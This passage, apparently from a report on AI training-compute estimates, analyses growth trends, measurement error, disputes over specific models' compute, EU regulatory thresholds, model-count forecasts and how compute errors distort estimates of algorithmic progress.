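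Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or a second trend may have started in late 2015, when large companies began to spend far more on a few systems. In the second case, OpenAI's trend line would have run from ordinary models at one end to exceptional ones at the other. They prefer the second explanation, partly because Alex Lyzhov had found that the single fast trend did not continue after 2017. Removing the seven large-scale models lowers growth over OpenAI's period from about 9.5x to 6.3x a year.

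The evidence for two trends is weaker than the table suggests. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a cutoff that reproduced their selection. The large-scale doubling time stayed between 10.3 and 11.6 months under other cutoffs, but that does not show that the two groups are separate.

The first row also shows training compute for all models doubling every 3.7 months in the first period and every 4.5 in the second, yet only every 5.7 months overall. This is possible only because the fitted line drops between the periods, from about 10^21 FLOP to 5 × 10^19. The AlphaGo systems raise the end of the first line, and the later sample may contain more small models, since the selection rule changed. Older models could qualify by having more than 1,000 citations, but models from 2020 onward had not had time to collect that many, so the team chose those subjectively.

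The useful growth rate depends on which models a forecaster cares about. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects and implied little about the compute available to a typical talented researcher. The largest models are also not always the best. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of under 1.6x a year, compared with about 5x a year for the largest runs.

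### AlphaGo and the break around 2018

Two systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have an outsized effect on the frontier trend. Epoch AI found in 2024 that frontier growth had slowed around 2018, with an interval of October 2016 to August 2019 for the date of the break. The estimated growth rate after the break depends on whether the data include the two systems and whether the fitted line can jump at the break as well as change slope.

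| Line fitted to frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | With the two AlphaGo systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5.3x a year | 5.3x a year |
| Bent, rate after the break | 3.3x a year | 4.2x a year |
| Bent with a jump, rate after the break | 4.4x a year | 4.8x a year |

The straight line hardly moves because the two systems fall near the middle of the record. They sit close to the joint in the bent line and pull it upward, which makes the earlier part steeper and the later part flatter. Projections at 3.3x and 4.8x a year differ by more than a factor of six after five years, even though both come from the same estimates of nearly the same models.

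Epoch AI excluded the systems as unusual examples of machine learning because most of their compute went into simulated games. That argument was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to apply now that developers train language models with reinforcement learning on text the models generate. A rule that excludes AlphaGo Zero for this reason should also reduce the compute counted for those language models.

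The slowdown appears with either choice of models. Changing errors in the estimates are also unlikely to have caused it. If compute had kept growing at 6.9x per year, the frontier rate before GPT-3, the estimates would have had to fall behind actual compute by a factor of more than 20 to show growth of 4.2x per year from 2018 to 2024. An error that large is unlikely because developers disclosed a good deal about many models of those years.

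The definition of a frontier model matters even more. Epoch AI's older definition, based on how far a model is above the average at the time, gives estimated growth in training compute of 3.7x a year, compared with 5.3x for the ten largest models in the same data. An error would have to drift by more than two orders of magnitude over 14 years to change the growth rate that much.

### Fixed rules and sensitivity tests

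A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by choosing the inclusion rule before fitting the line and basing it only on information available at each model's release. For example, the rule could include each model that was among the ten largest when it was released. A rule requiring more than 1,000 citations would not qualify, because older papers have had longer to collect them.

When a database changes its rules for which models to include, growth rates from before and after the change are comparable only if both are refitted on the same version. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records, for example, that in May 2025 it clarified which models count as frontier models. Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting only record-setting models, because a few expensive projects dominate that sample. Dropping the two AlphaGo systems from their recent record-setters increased the sample from seven models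 to nine, because later models could then set records.

Epoch AI tested its own rule by varying the number of top models from 5 to 20. Growth since 2010 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year, so the choice of ten is not driving the result. That test cannot detect an error shared by all the estimates, and neither can multiplying each estimate by its own random factor. For drift, it is easier to calculate how large the error would need to be to change the conclusion:

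drift needed = (fitted slope − alternative slope) × years

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year. If the compute estimates had drifted upward by a factor of 3.4 over five and a half years, the true rate would be 4x. A true rate of 2.5x would require a drift by a factor of 45. A 3.4x drift is conceivable, but a 45x drift would need a fault that nobody has identified.

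### Checks from chips and data centers

Data series not derived from training-run estimates provide a better check. Epoch AI publishes several, and the table shows them as yearly growth rates.

| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Installed computing power of Nvidia chips | Since 2020 | 2.3x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5x |
| Computing power of the largest AI data center | Since August 2024 | 3.3x |
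| Electrical power used by OpenAI | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 3.1x |
| Computing power used by OpenAI | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1x |

All of them grow more slowly than the estimated 5x a year for training runs, but this does not prove that the estimates have drifted. A run's compute is the product of the computing power of the world's chips, the developer's share of them, the fraction of that share used for the run, the run's length and utilization. If the installed stock of chips grew at the rate Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's, the largest runs must have grown about fiftyfold relative to that stock in five years for the estimates to be right. That is possible if the runs began by using a small share of the stock, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute still goes to uses other than frontier AI.

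Chip sales can also speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to training runs. Epoch AI found that they grew about 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came to market. OpenAI's computing power is the closest match to what the forecaster wants, and its growth of 4.1x falls inside the 4x to 6x interval for training runs. But that figure covers only one company over two years, and Epoch AI had to convert OpenAI's figures for electrical power into chips.

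Capacity is more useful for testing a single large estimate. Epoch AI lists xAI's Colossus 1 at the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025. At 40% utilization and 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the site would need about 72 days to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4. If the true figure were ten times higher, the run would have taken two years, but xAI released the model less than a year after Colossus opened. If it were ten times lower, the run would have taken a week, so capacity doesn't rule that out. Checks of this kind limit how far an estimate can be too low, which is the error that uncounted post-training and unreported 8-bit arithmetic would cause.

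## Slowdowns, rankings and legal thresholds

A tenfold error is small compared with a decade of growth in training compute. But even a twofold or threefold error can change conclusions about whether growth has recently slowed, which of two rivals trained the larger model, and whether a model is above a legal limit.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

Suppose growth falls from 4.5x to 2.5x a year. The slope of the trend drops from 0.653 to 0.398 OOM a year, a change of 0.255. A forecaster who knows the old rate exactly fits a new line to the models released since the change, and waits until its slope is two standard errors below the old one. With ten new models a year there are 10T models after T years, and the slope-error formula becomes

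standard error = 1.10 × σ / T^1.5

Twice this error falls to 0.255 after 3.0 years if 90% of estimates are within tenfold of the truth, and after 1.8 years if 90% are within threefold. By then, a forecast still using the old rate would be 5.8 times too high in the first case and 2.9 times too high in the second.

Two standard errors is a lenient test. When the expected change is exactly that large, random errors give the forecaster only an even chance of seeing a change at least that big. The table shows how the waiting time varies with the assumptions.

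| Change in growth | Wait if errors are within 10x | Wait if errors are within 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5x to 2.5x a year | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| The same, with an 80% chance of detection | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
| The same, with the old rate as uncertain as Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 4.5x to 3.5x a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 4.5x to 1.5x a year | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

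These times account only for measurement error. Frontier models also differ in actual size, and the total scatter from both sources, 0.73 OOM, would make the wait for the first case 3.4 years. Perfect data would shorten that to 2.3 years if current errors are tenfold, but only to 3.2 years if they are threefold.

A forecaster can shorten the wait by comparing new models with the old line's height as well as its slope. If the forecaster also knows the height exactly, the waits in the first row fall to 1.9 and 1.2 years. This shortcut is risky because it fails if the average error changes when growth does. Suppose growth stays at 4.5x but estimators suddenly start to miss half of each model's compute, perhaps because they leave out post-training. After 1.9 years, the forecaster would measure growth of about 2.6x a year, which is almost exactly the slowdown they were looking for.

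Fitting one line to the whole record can hide a slowdown. If compute grew 5x a year for four years and then 2.5x a year for two, a line through all six years would give average growth of 4.2x a year. Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x a year for growth since 2020 is consistent with a recent slowdown of that size.

Growth in training compute may slow once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Compute growth would then fall from 4.5x a year to about 3.2x unless developers added chips faster to compensate. A slowdown that began at the start of 2027 would reach two standard errors in 2031 with tenfold errors in the compute estimates,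 or in 2029 with threefold errors.

### Lyzhov's 2021 claim and the AlphaStar dispute

Alex Lyzhov reported such a slowdown in a short LessWrong post from April 2021, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. He added his own estimates for the most ambitious systems since 2018 to OpenAI's 2018 chart, and found less than one doubling in the compute of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required training a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which he estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

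The main challenge concerned AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Lyzhov estimated its training compute at 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. A commenter called Bucky pointed to an earlier calculation on the same forum that gave 2.4 × 10^24, twelve times as much, and suggested that the trend was "roughly on track". Extending OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 at the 3.4-month doubling time gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for January 2019, when DeepMind first described AlphaStar. The higher estimate is close to that figure, while Lyzhov's is about one-sixteenth of it.

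Both calculations multiply hardware by time, and Bucky listed the inputs that differed:

| Input | Lyzhov | Earlier calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 12 | 600 |
| Days of training | 44 | 14 |
| TPUs for each agent | 32 | 16 |
| Utilization | 33% | 50% |
| Total | 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

The number of agents accounts for most of the gap. According to DeepMind's blog post, each agent trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs, and a chart in the post showed about 600 versions of the program. The earlier calculation treated these versions as separate agents that used chips for much of the two weeks. Lyzhov replied that most were saved copies, kept as fixed opponents for newer versions. He had taken his numbers from DeepMind's later paper in *Nature*, which described twelve agents, each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days.

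The paper is better evidence than an ambiguous sentence in a blog post, though it describes a later, larger version of the experiment. Lyzhov's figure also contained a mistake. Robi Rahman, who helped collect Epoch AI's data, later commented that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold several of them, and that the right figure was 6 × 10^22. The three estimates for one well-documented system therefore span a factor of 40.

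The dispute mattered more for the date of the slowdown than for Lyzhov's conclusion, because no plausible correction to the AlphaStar estimate could make the data fit a doubling time of 3.4 months. If AlphaStar had taken 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the trend would have held until early 2019, but GPT-3 would have used only an eighth as much in 2020. According to Lyzhov's own survey, nobody had trained anything larger by April 2021, by which time continuing OpenAI's trend would have required a further increase of about 200 times.

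Lyzhov was right that the old trend had ended, but the near standstill he described did not last. He mentioned in the comments that the writer Gwern Branwen saw disruptions in supply and demand as one cause, which might be temporary. If the compute used in the largest training run had kept doubling only every three years after GPT-3, it would have reached about 10^24 FLOP by July 2025. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, released that month, is 500 times higher. Lyzhov's finding of a near standstill also depended heavily on starting from AlphaGo Zero, an outlier.

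Epoch AI later found a milder slowdown around 2018, to about 4.2x a year, but it is clear only among frontier models. For those models, a line with a bend fitted better than a straight one in all 1,000 of Epoch AI's resamplings. For all notable models, whose sizes vary much more, the bent line fitted better in only 42%.

Epoch AI could not establish the cause. It suggested that early experiments had used few of the chips available, so developers could scale up quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain. If so, a forecaster in 2017 might have predicted the slowdown by asking how many chips developers had.

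### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A similar debate followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern, but Epoch AI concluded that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. This finding seemed to support headlines that scaling was dead.

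Epoch AI had no reliable total for either model, so it argued from OpenAI's incentives and the time it had available. From about September 2024, developers learned to use post-training to teach models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training using the new methods could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training without them.

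Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used a smaller training run partly because applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, more computing capacity to run them and more high-quality training data. OpenAI was also short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since at least November 2023. A smaller model would also have been cheaper to run, although Epoch AI is unsure how much that affected the decision.

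The argument is plausible, but it is an inference about a company's decisions, and the tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. Direct estimates would not easily have settled which model used more compute either. If two models differ by a factor of nine, as in the illustration, and each estimate has an independent tenfold interval, the estimates rank them correctly 87% of the time. If the true difference is twofold, that falls to 64%.

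Even if Epoch AI is right, a drop between two models from one company is weak evidence of a slowdown across the field. xAI released Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, a month before GPT-5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it could scale post-training productively, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It also said that shortages of pre-training data or reinforcement learning tasks might prevent this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the comparison Epoch AI published that month ranks it by capability rather than training compute, so it doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

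### Ranking developers

Leads between developers are often a matter of months. At 4.5x a year, a four-month lead in training compute is a factor of 4.5^(1/3), or 1.65. If the two estimates have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the error in their ratio has a standard deviation of σ√2, and

chance of the right order = Φ(log10 R / (σ√2))

where R is the true ratio and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value.

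| Lead at 4.5x a year | Ratio of compute | Right order, if errors are within 10x | Right order, if errors are within 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.65x | 60% | 70% |
| 8 months | 2.7x | 69% | 86% |
| 12 months | 4.5x | 78% | 94% |
| 24 months | 20x | 94% | over 99% |

Estimates within a factor of ten are thus little better than a coin toss for telling which of two rivals is ahead when the lead is four months. An outsider would need estimates within a factor of about 1.6 to rank them correctly nine times in ten. With estimates within a factor of ten, the lead would have to be about 20 months for the same accuracy.

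The choice of estimation method can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI's guess for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 but below the hardware-based one. Grok 4's lead over Claude Opus 4 is more certain. The range for Claude Opus 4 has an upper end of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so Grok 4's estimate would have to be more than 2.5 times too high for it to rank below Claude Opus 4.

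Errors that two estimates share cancel out of their ratio. For example, if two models were trained on the same kind of chip and the assumed utilization is wrong, both estimates may be off by the same factor. But the shared part of the error has to be large to help much. If it makes up half of the error variance, the chance of correctly identifying which model has a four-month lead rises only from 60% to 64%, and if it makes up nine tenths, the chance is 79%. A developer's statement that one model used some multiple of another's compute is more useful, provided the developer knows both totals.

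Analysts can use records of physical capacity to rank developers by what they are able to train. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data center, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. A gap that large is easy to see, but the owner of the largest site may divide its computing power among many jobs.

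Tests are a more direct way than training compute to compare models' capabilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a two-point gap represents less than two months of progress. The order also depends on the subject, as Astra set a record on mathematics while Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, by 167 to 164.

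The same approach can measure a lag in months. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A lag of that length would correspond to a 2.1- to 2.4-fold difference in training compute, which is too small to measure with estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten. But test scores cannot be used to rank models by training compute, as the case of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 shows.

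### Models near a legal threshold

A legal threshold turns an estimate of training compute into a yes-or-no question. Suppose an outsider estimates that a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with a 90% interval that extends a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate is 0.48 orders of magnitude, or 0.78 standard deviations, above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so there is about a 78% chance that the model exceeds that threshold and about a 20% chance that it exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

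| Estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^25, if within 10x | Above 10^25, if within 3x | Above 10^26, if within 10x | Above 10^26, if within 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 31% | 15% | 2% | under 1% |
| 1 × 10^25 | 50% | 50% | 5% | under 1% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 78% | 95% | 20% | 4% |
| 1 × 10^26 | 95% | over 99% | 50% | 50% |

If GPT-4's "Speculative" grade is taken literally, there is only a 64% chance that its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Percentages like this one are correct only if each interval reflects everything the estimator believes about the model's compute. If an interval describes only the error of the method, the chances should be lower, because small models outnumber large ones, so an estimate just above a threshold is more likely to be an overestimate.

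Both thresholds come from regulation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains how the EU AI Act uses the lower one. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The higher threshold defined "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US federal rules issued by the Biden administration in January 2025.

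The EU rules require far more precision from providers than outsiders can usually achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, allow providers to use any method but require them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission expects the result to be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A reported 10^25 FLOP could therefore mean anything from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25. If a provider reports between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. Compute growing 4.5x a year crosses that range in five months.

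The guidelines describe the same two methods that outsiders use, and their worked examples show how tight the margin is. For one unnamed language model, the Commission took a figure of 370,000 H100 chip-hours from a public description, assumed 50% utilization and calculated a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30% utilization, which is within the usual range for large runs, the total would be 40% lower and outside the margin. A developer with records of the actual utilization would not have to assume a figure.

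Outsiders also need to count the same compute as the European Commission. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, whatever the number format. This includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer later discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments whose results the developer throws away, and training a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns.

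Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. But suppose the developer also had an existing model with 200 billion parameters generate 11 trillion tokens, and included a tenth of them in the 20 trillion. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating all 11 trillion took another 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the legal total to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who counted only the training run would be within a factor of two of that total but would wrongly place the model below the threshold.

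### What developers know about their own compute

A developer knows how many chips and how much data it used, so it does not have to infer them from rumours or test scores. Erben and colleagues list this among the advantages of compute thresholds. Developers can estimate compute before training and know it before release, and cloud companies can help verify it without seeing how the model works. A company that must comply can therefore rarely use tenfold uncertainty as an excuse. Its remaining uncertainty is mostly about runs that have not finished, or about what counts towards the threshold.

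Companies that modify other developers' models are a partial exception. The guidelines also set compute thresholds for them, and they may not know how much compute the original developer used.

Outside estimates still matter to a regulator looking for companies that failed to report. If the 90% intervals on its estimates extend tenfold in either direction, it has to ask about every model estimated above 10^24 to have a 95% chance of catching one exactly at 10^25. With threefold intervals, it can start at 3.3 × 10^24. The European Commission can then request information from the provider, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Erben and colleagues also discuss finding undeclared runs by comparing the two estimation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters.

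This may not help forecasters, because the Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains in this way. Public databases may therefore remain uncertain even if the legal record becomes precise. Erben and colleagues note that, among developers of the new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its methods and compute.

### Forecasting the number of models above a threshold

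Regulators also need to know how many models they will have to supervise. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the number of released models above several thresholds. They extrapolate total compute and then divide it among models:

- Compute for all AI work grows by a median of 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of Dean's 3.4x, which counts three times, and the 6.3x growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023.

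- Training of released models gets 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

- The largest model of the year gets between 5% and 50% of that training compute, with values near 16% the most common.

- The rest follows the pattern of 2017 to 2023, in which models in each tenfold size band received about ten times as much compute in total as those in the band below.

The last assumption implies roughly equal numbers of models in each band, since models ten times as large also cost ten times as much. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

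| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 117 (76 to 201) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0 to 0) | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |

The intervals cover uncertainty about growth and the division of compute, but not errors in the underlying estimates. The table gives a rough idea of the effect of an error shared by all the estimates. If every estimate were ten times too high, the true count above 10^25 would be the one listed for 10^26. The median would fall from 165 to 81 for 2028, and from 45 to 7 for 2025. A tenfold error changes the count by the largest proportion when the threshold is close to the training compute of the largest models at the time, which is also when a regulator first has to decide whom to supervise.

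Independent errors do not cancel completely in a count either. More models lie just below a threshold than far above it, so overestimates push more models over the line than underestimates pull back. If the number of models falls by a constant factor F with each order of magnitude, measured counts are too high by a factor of

e^(σ² × (ln F)² / 2)

In the 2028 median forecasts, about twice as many models exceed 10^25 FLOP as exceed 10^26 (F is about 2), so tenfold errors inflate the count by only 10%. In April 2025, about 30 known models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26, so F was about 15. With F at 15, tenfold errors would nearly quadruple the count and threefold errors would raise it by 36%.

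Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside its 90% interval. For 2023, their median was 22 models above 10^24 FLOP, with an interval from 13 to 44, and Epoch AI's database had 19. This is mild support, because they chose the model's settings using data from the same years. Their median of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 is close to Epoch AI's projection of about 30, though both groups relied on the same database.

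That database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. The number of regulated models may also differ from the medians because some developers will not offer their models in the EU, and because it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. Kumar and Manning thought that models released before August 2025 might escape the EU rules, but the Commission's guidelines give their providers until August 2027 to comply.

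A relative threshold would keep the number of regulated models steadier. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the median stays steady because of their assumptions. If models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, those within this range average 39% of the largest model's compute. Together they receive 90% of all training compute, so if the largest model takes 16% of the total, the range holds 0.90 / (0.16 × 0.39), or about 14 models, however fast the total grows.

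Erben and colleagues similarly recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. To apply a relative rule, however, every developer would need to know the compute used in the largest run as well as in its own. With Grok 4 estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cut-off would be a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25. If the Grok 4 estimate were three times too high, the correct cut-off would be 1.7 × 10^25, and developers with models between the two cut-offs would wrongly conclude that the rule did not apply to them.

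## Using compute to explain algorithmic progress and capability

When researchers plot compute estimates against release dates, which are public, random errors in the estimates move the points only up or down and mostly average out in the trend line. When they instead put compute on the horizontal axis to measure how much capability extra compute brings, random errors make the effect of compute look smaller than it is, and adding more models to the dataset does not correct this.

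### Why random errors flatten the line

Suppose test scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of true compute. Random errors spread the compute figures over a wider range than the true values, but the scores stay the same. The same rise in scores then covers a longer horizontal distance, so the fitted line is too flat. Statisticians call this attenuation:

estimated effect = true effect × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

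Here τ is the standard deviation of true log compute across the models and σ is the standard deviation of the errors, both in OOM. With tenfold errors, σ is 0.61 and σ² is 0.37. If τ is 2 OOM, as in a database that runs from small academic models to frontier models, the estimated effect is 4 / 4.37, or 92%, of the true effect. If τ is 0.3 OOM, so that most models are within a factor of two of their average, the estimated effect is 0.09 / 0.46, or 20%, of the true effect.

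| Spread of true compute (τ) | Effect kept, if errors are within 10x | Effect kept, if errors are within 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM | 92% | 98% |
| 1 OOM | 73% | 92% |
| 0.3 OOM | 20% | 52% |

Including release date in the analysis makes attenuation worse, because τ then includes only the differences in compute that the date doesn't predict. Epoch AI's frontier models have a scatter of 0.73 OOM around their trend, including measurement error. If the errors are tenfold, real differences make up 30% of the variance around the trend, and the estimated effect of compute shrinks to 30% of its true size. With threefold errors, it shrinks to 84%.

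The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to true compute. When an estimator instead fills a gap with a typical value for similar models, the true values scatter around the estimate, and this kind of error does not flatten the line. Estimates for secret models probably contain both kinds of error.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind. It compared the training compute of 809 language models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, controlling for release period and developer. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 OOM. If every compute figure had a tenfold error, the estimated effect of compute would shrink to 59% of its size, even before controlling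 for period and developer. The actual reduction is probably much smaller, because most of the models are open-weight and their developers published the model size and amount of training data.

### How compute errors enter algorithmic progress

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers infer it from the part of a capability gain that extra compute doesn't explain. In its simplest form, the calculation starts from a line

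capability = k × log10 C + b

where k is the capability gained from each OOM of compute and b rises as algorithms improve. It follows that

algorithmic progress in OOM a year = capability growth / k − compute growth

For example, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale using only benchmark scores, not compute or dates. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The most capable models have improved by 0.55 units a year, and the study's average k is equivalent to 0.39 units per OOM. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.42 OOM a year. Compute growth of 4.5x a year accounts for 0.65 OOM of that, which leaves 0.77 OOM, or 5.9x a year. Ho and colleagues also got about 6x, using the rise in b among frontier models.

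An error that multiplies every compute figure by the same factor changes b equally for all models and has no effect on the result. If the error drifts over time, it changes the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by the same factor as it changes the estimated growth rate of compute. For example, if compute grew 4x a year but the estimates show 5x, the calculation gives algorithmic progress of 5.3x a year instead of 6.6x.

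Random errors do more damage because they shrink k, which is in the denominator. The table repeats the example with different degrees of attenuation.

| Share of the true k that the fit keeps | Estimated algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.9x a year |
| 92% | 8x a year |
| 80% | 13x a year |
| 50% | 155x a year |

Tenfold errors are therefore tolerable if k is estimated from models of very different sizes, but they make the result useless if k is estimated from a few competing frontier models.

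### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of algorithmic progress are usually compared with the 3x a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They related how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text to the models' size, data and release year. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, found 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of capability levels, he fitted a line over time to the compute of the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates, and its author's own guess is 10x a year.

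| Estimate | Method | Progress a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model, 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, recalculated on newer data) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | k from three Llama families | 6x | 1x to 50x across the families |
| Ho and colleagues, pooled | k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x (95%) |
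| Ho and colleagues, direct | Least compute used to reach a capability level | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x across levels |
| Scher | Least compute used to reach a capability level | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted mean) | 2x to 30,000x across levels |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | Judgement, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Errors in compute are not the main reason for the wide range around the 6x estimate, since the compute figures for the Llama models are fairly reliable. However, each family has only four models, and the results vary widely. The first two families give progress of 5x and 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Fitting all models together narrows the interval but biases k upward, whereas attenuation would bias it downward. The upward bias arises because newer models tend to have both more compute and better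 algorithms, so the fit attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute.

Compute errors matter more for Scher's method, because it selects the models with the lowest estimates. Suppose one model reaches a capability level this year, and ten more reach it next year with the same true compute. With tenfold errors, the lowest of the ten new estimates will on average be nearly nine times too low, and the method will report rapid progress where there was none. An early version of the analysis gave about 200x a year, largely because of wrong database entries for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher corrected them and repeated the analysis with different grades of compute estimate:

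| Compute estimates included | Median | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70x a year | 55x a year |
| Confident and Likely | 16x a year | 57x a year |
| Confident only | 13x a year | 47x a year |

Adding the Speculative estimates more than quadruples the median, but removing the Likely ones lowers both results by only about a fifth. Choosing between the median and the weighted mean matters more than removing the Likely estimates, since it changes the result by a factor of 3.5 on the same data.

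The gap between 6x and 57x is 0.98 orders of magnitude. Switching to the direct method, which gives 10x on Ho and colleagues' own data, accounts for about 0.22 of that. Scher's different models and capability index add another 0.21, and his weighting of the capability levels adds 0.55. Compute errors contribute an unknown amount to each step, since even the Confident figures can be off by threefold. But the filtering suggests that method and model choice account for most of the gap.

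The studies also measure different things. Scher measures "catch-up" progress, the fall in compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. A developer can catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but it does not give a developer a way to exceed the best model. Including distilled models made little difference to the main method's estimate, which is about 5x with them included.

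One commenter on Scher's post objected that the method could not be reliable when its detailed results ranged from 1.2x to more than 19,000x a year. But the commenter's own forecast was similar to Scher's. The commenter expected the compute needed for a particular score to fall about 13-fold in a year, and Scher expected it to fall 20-fold.

### Problems that exact compute figures would not solve

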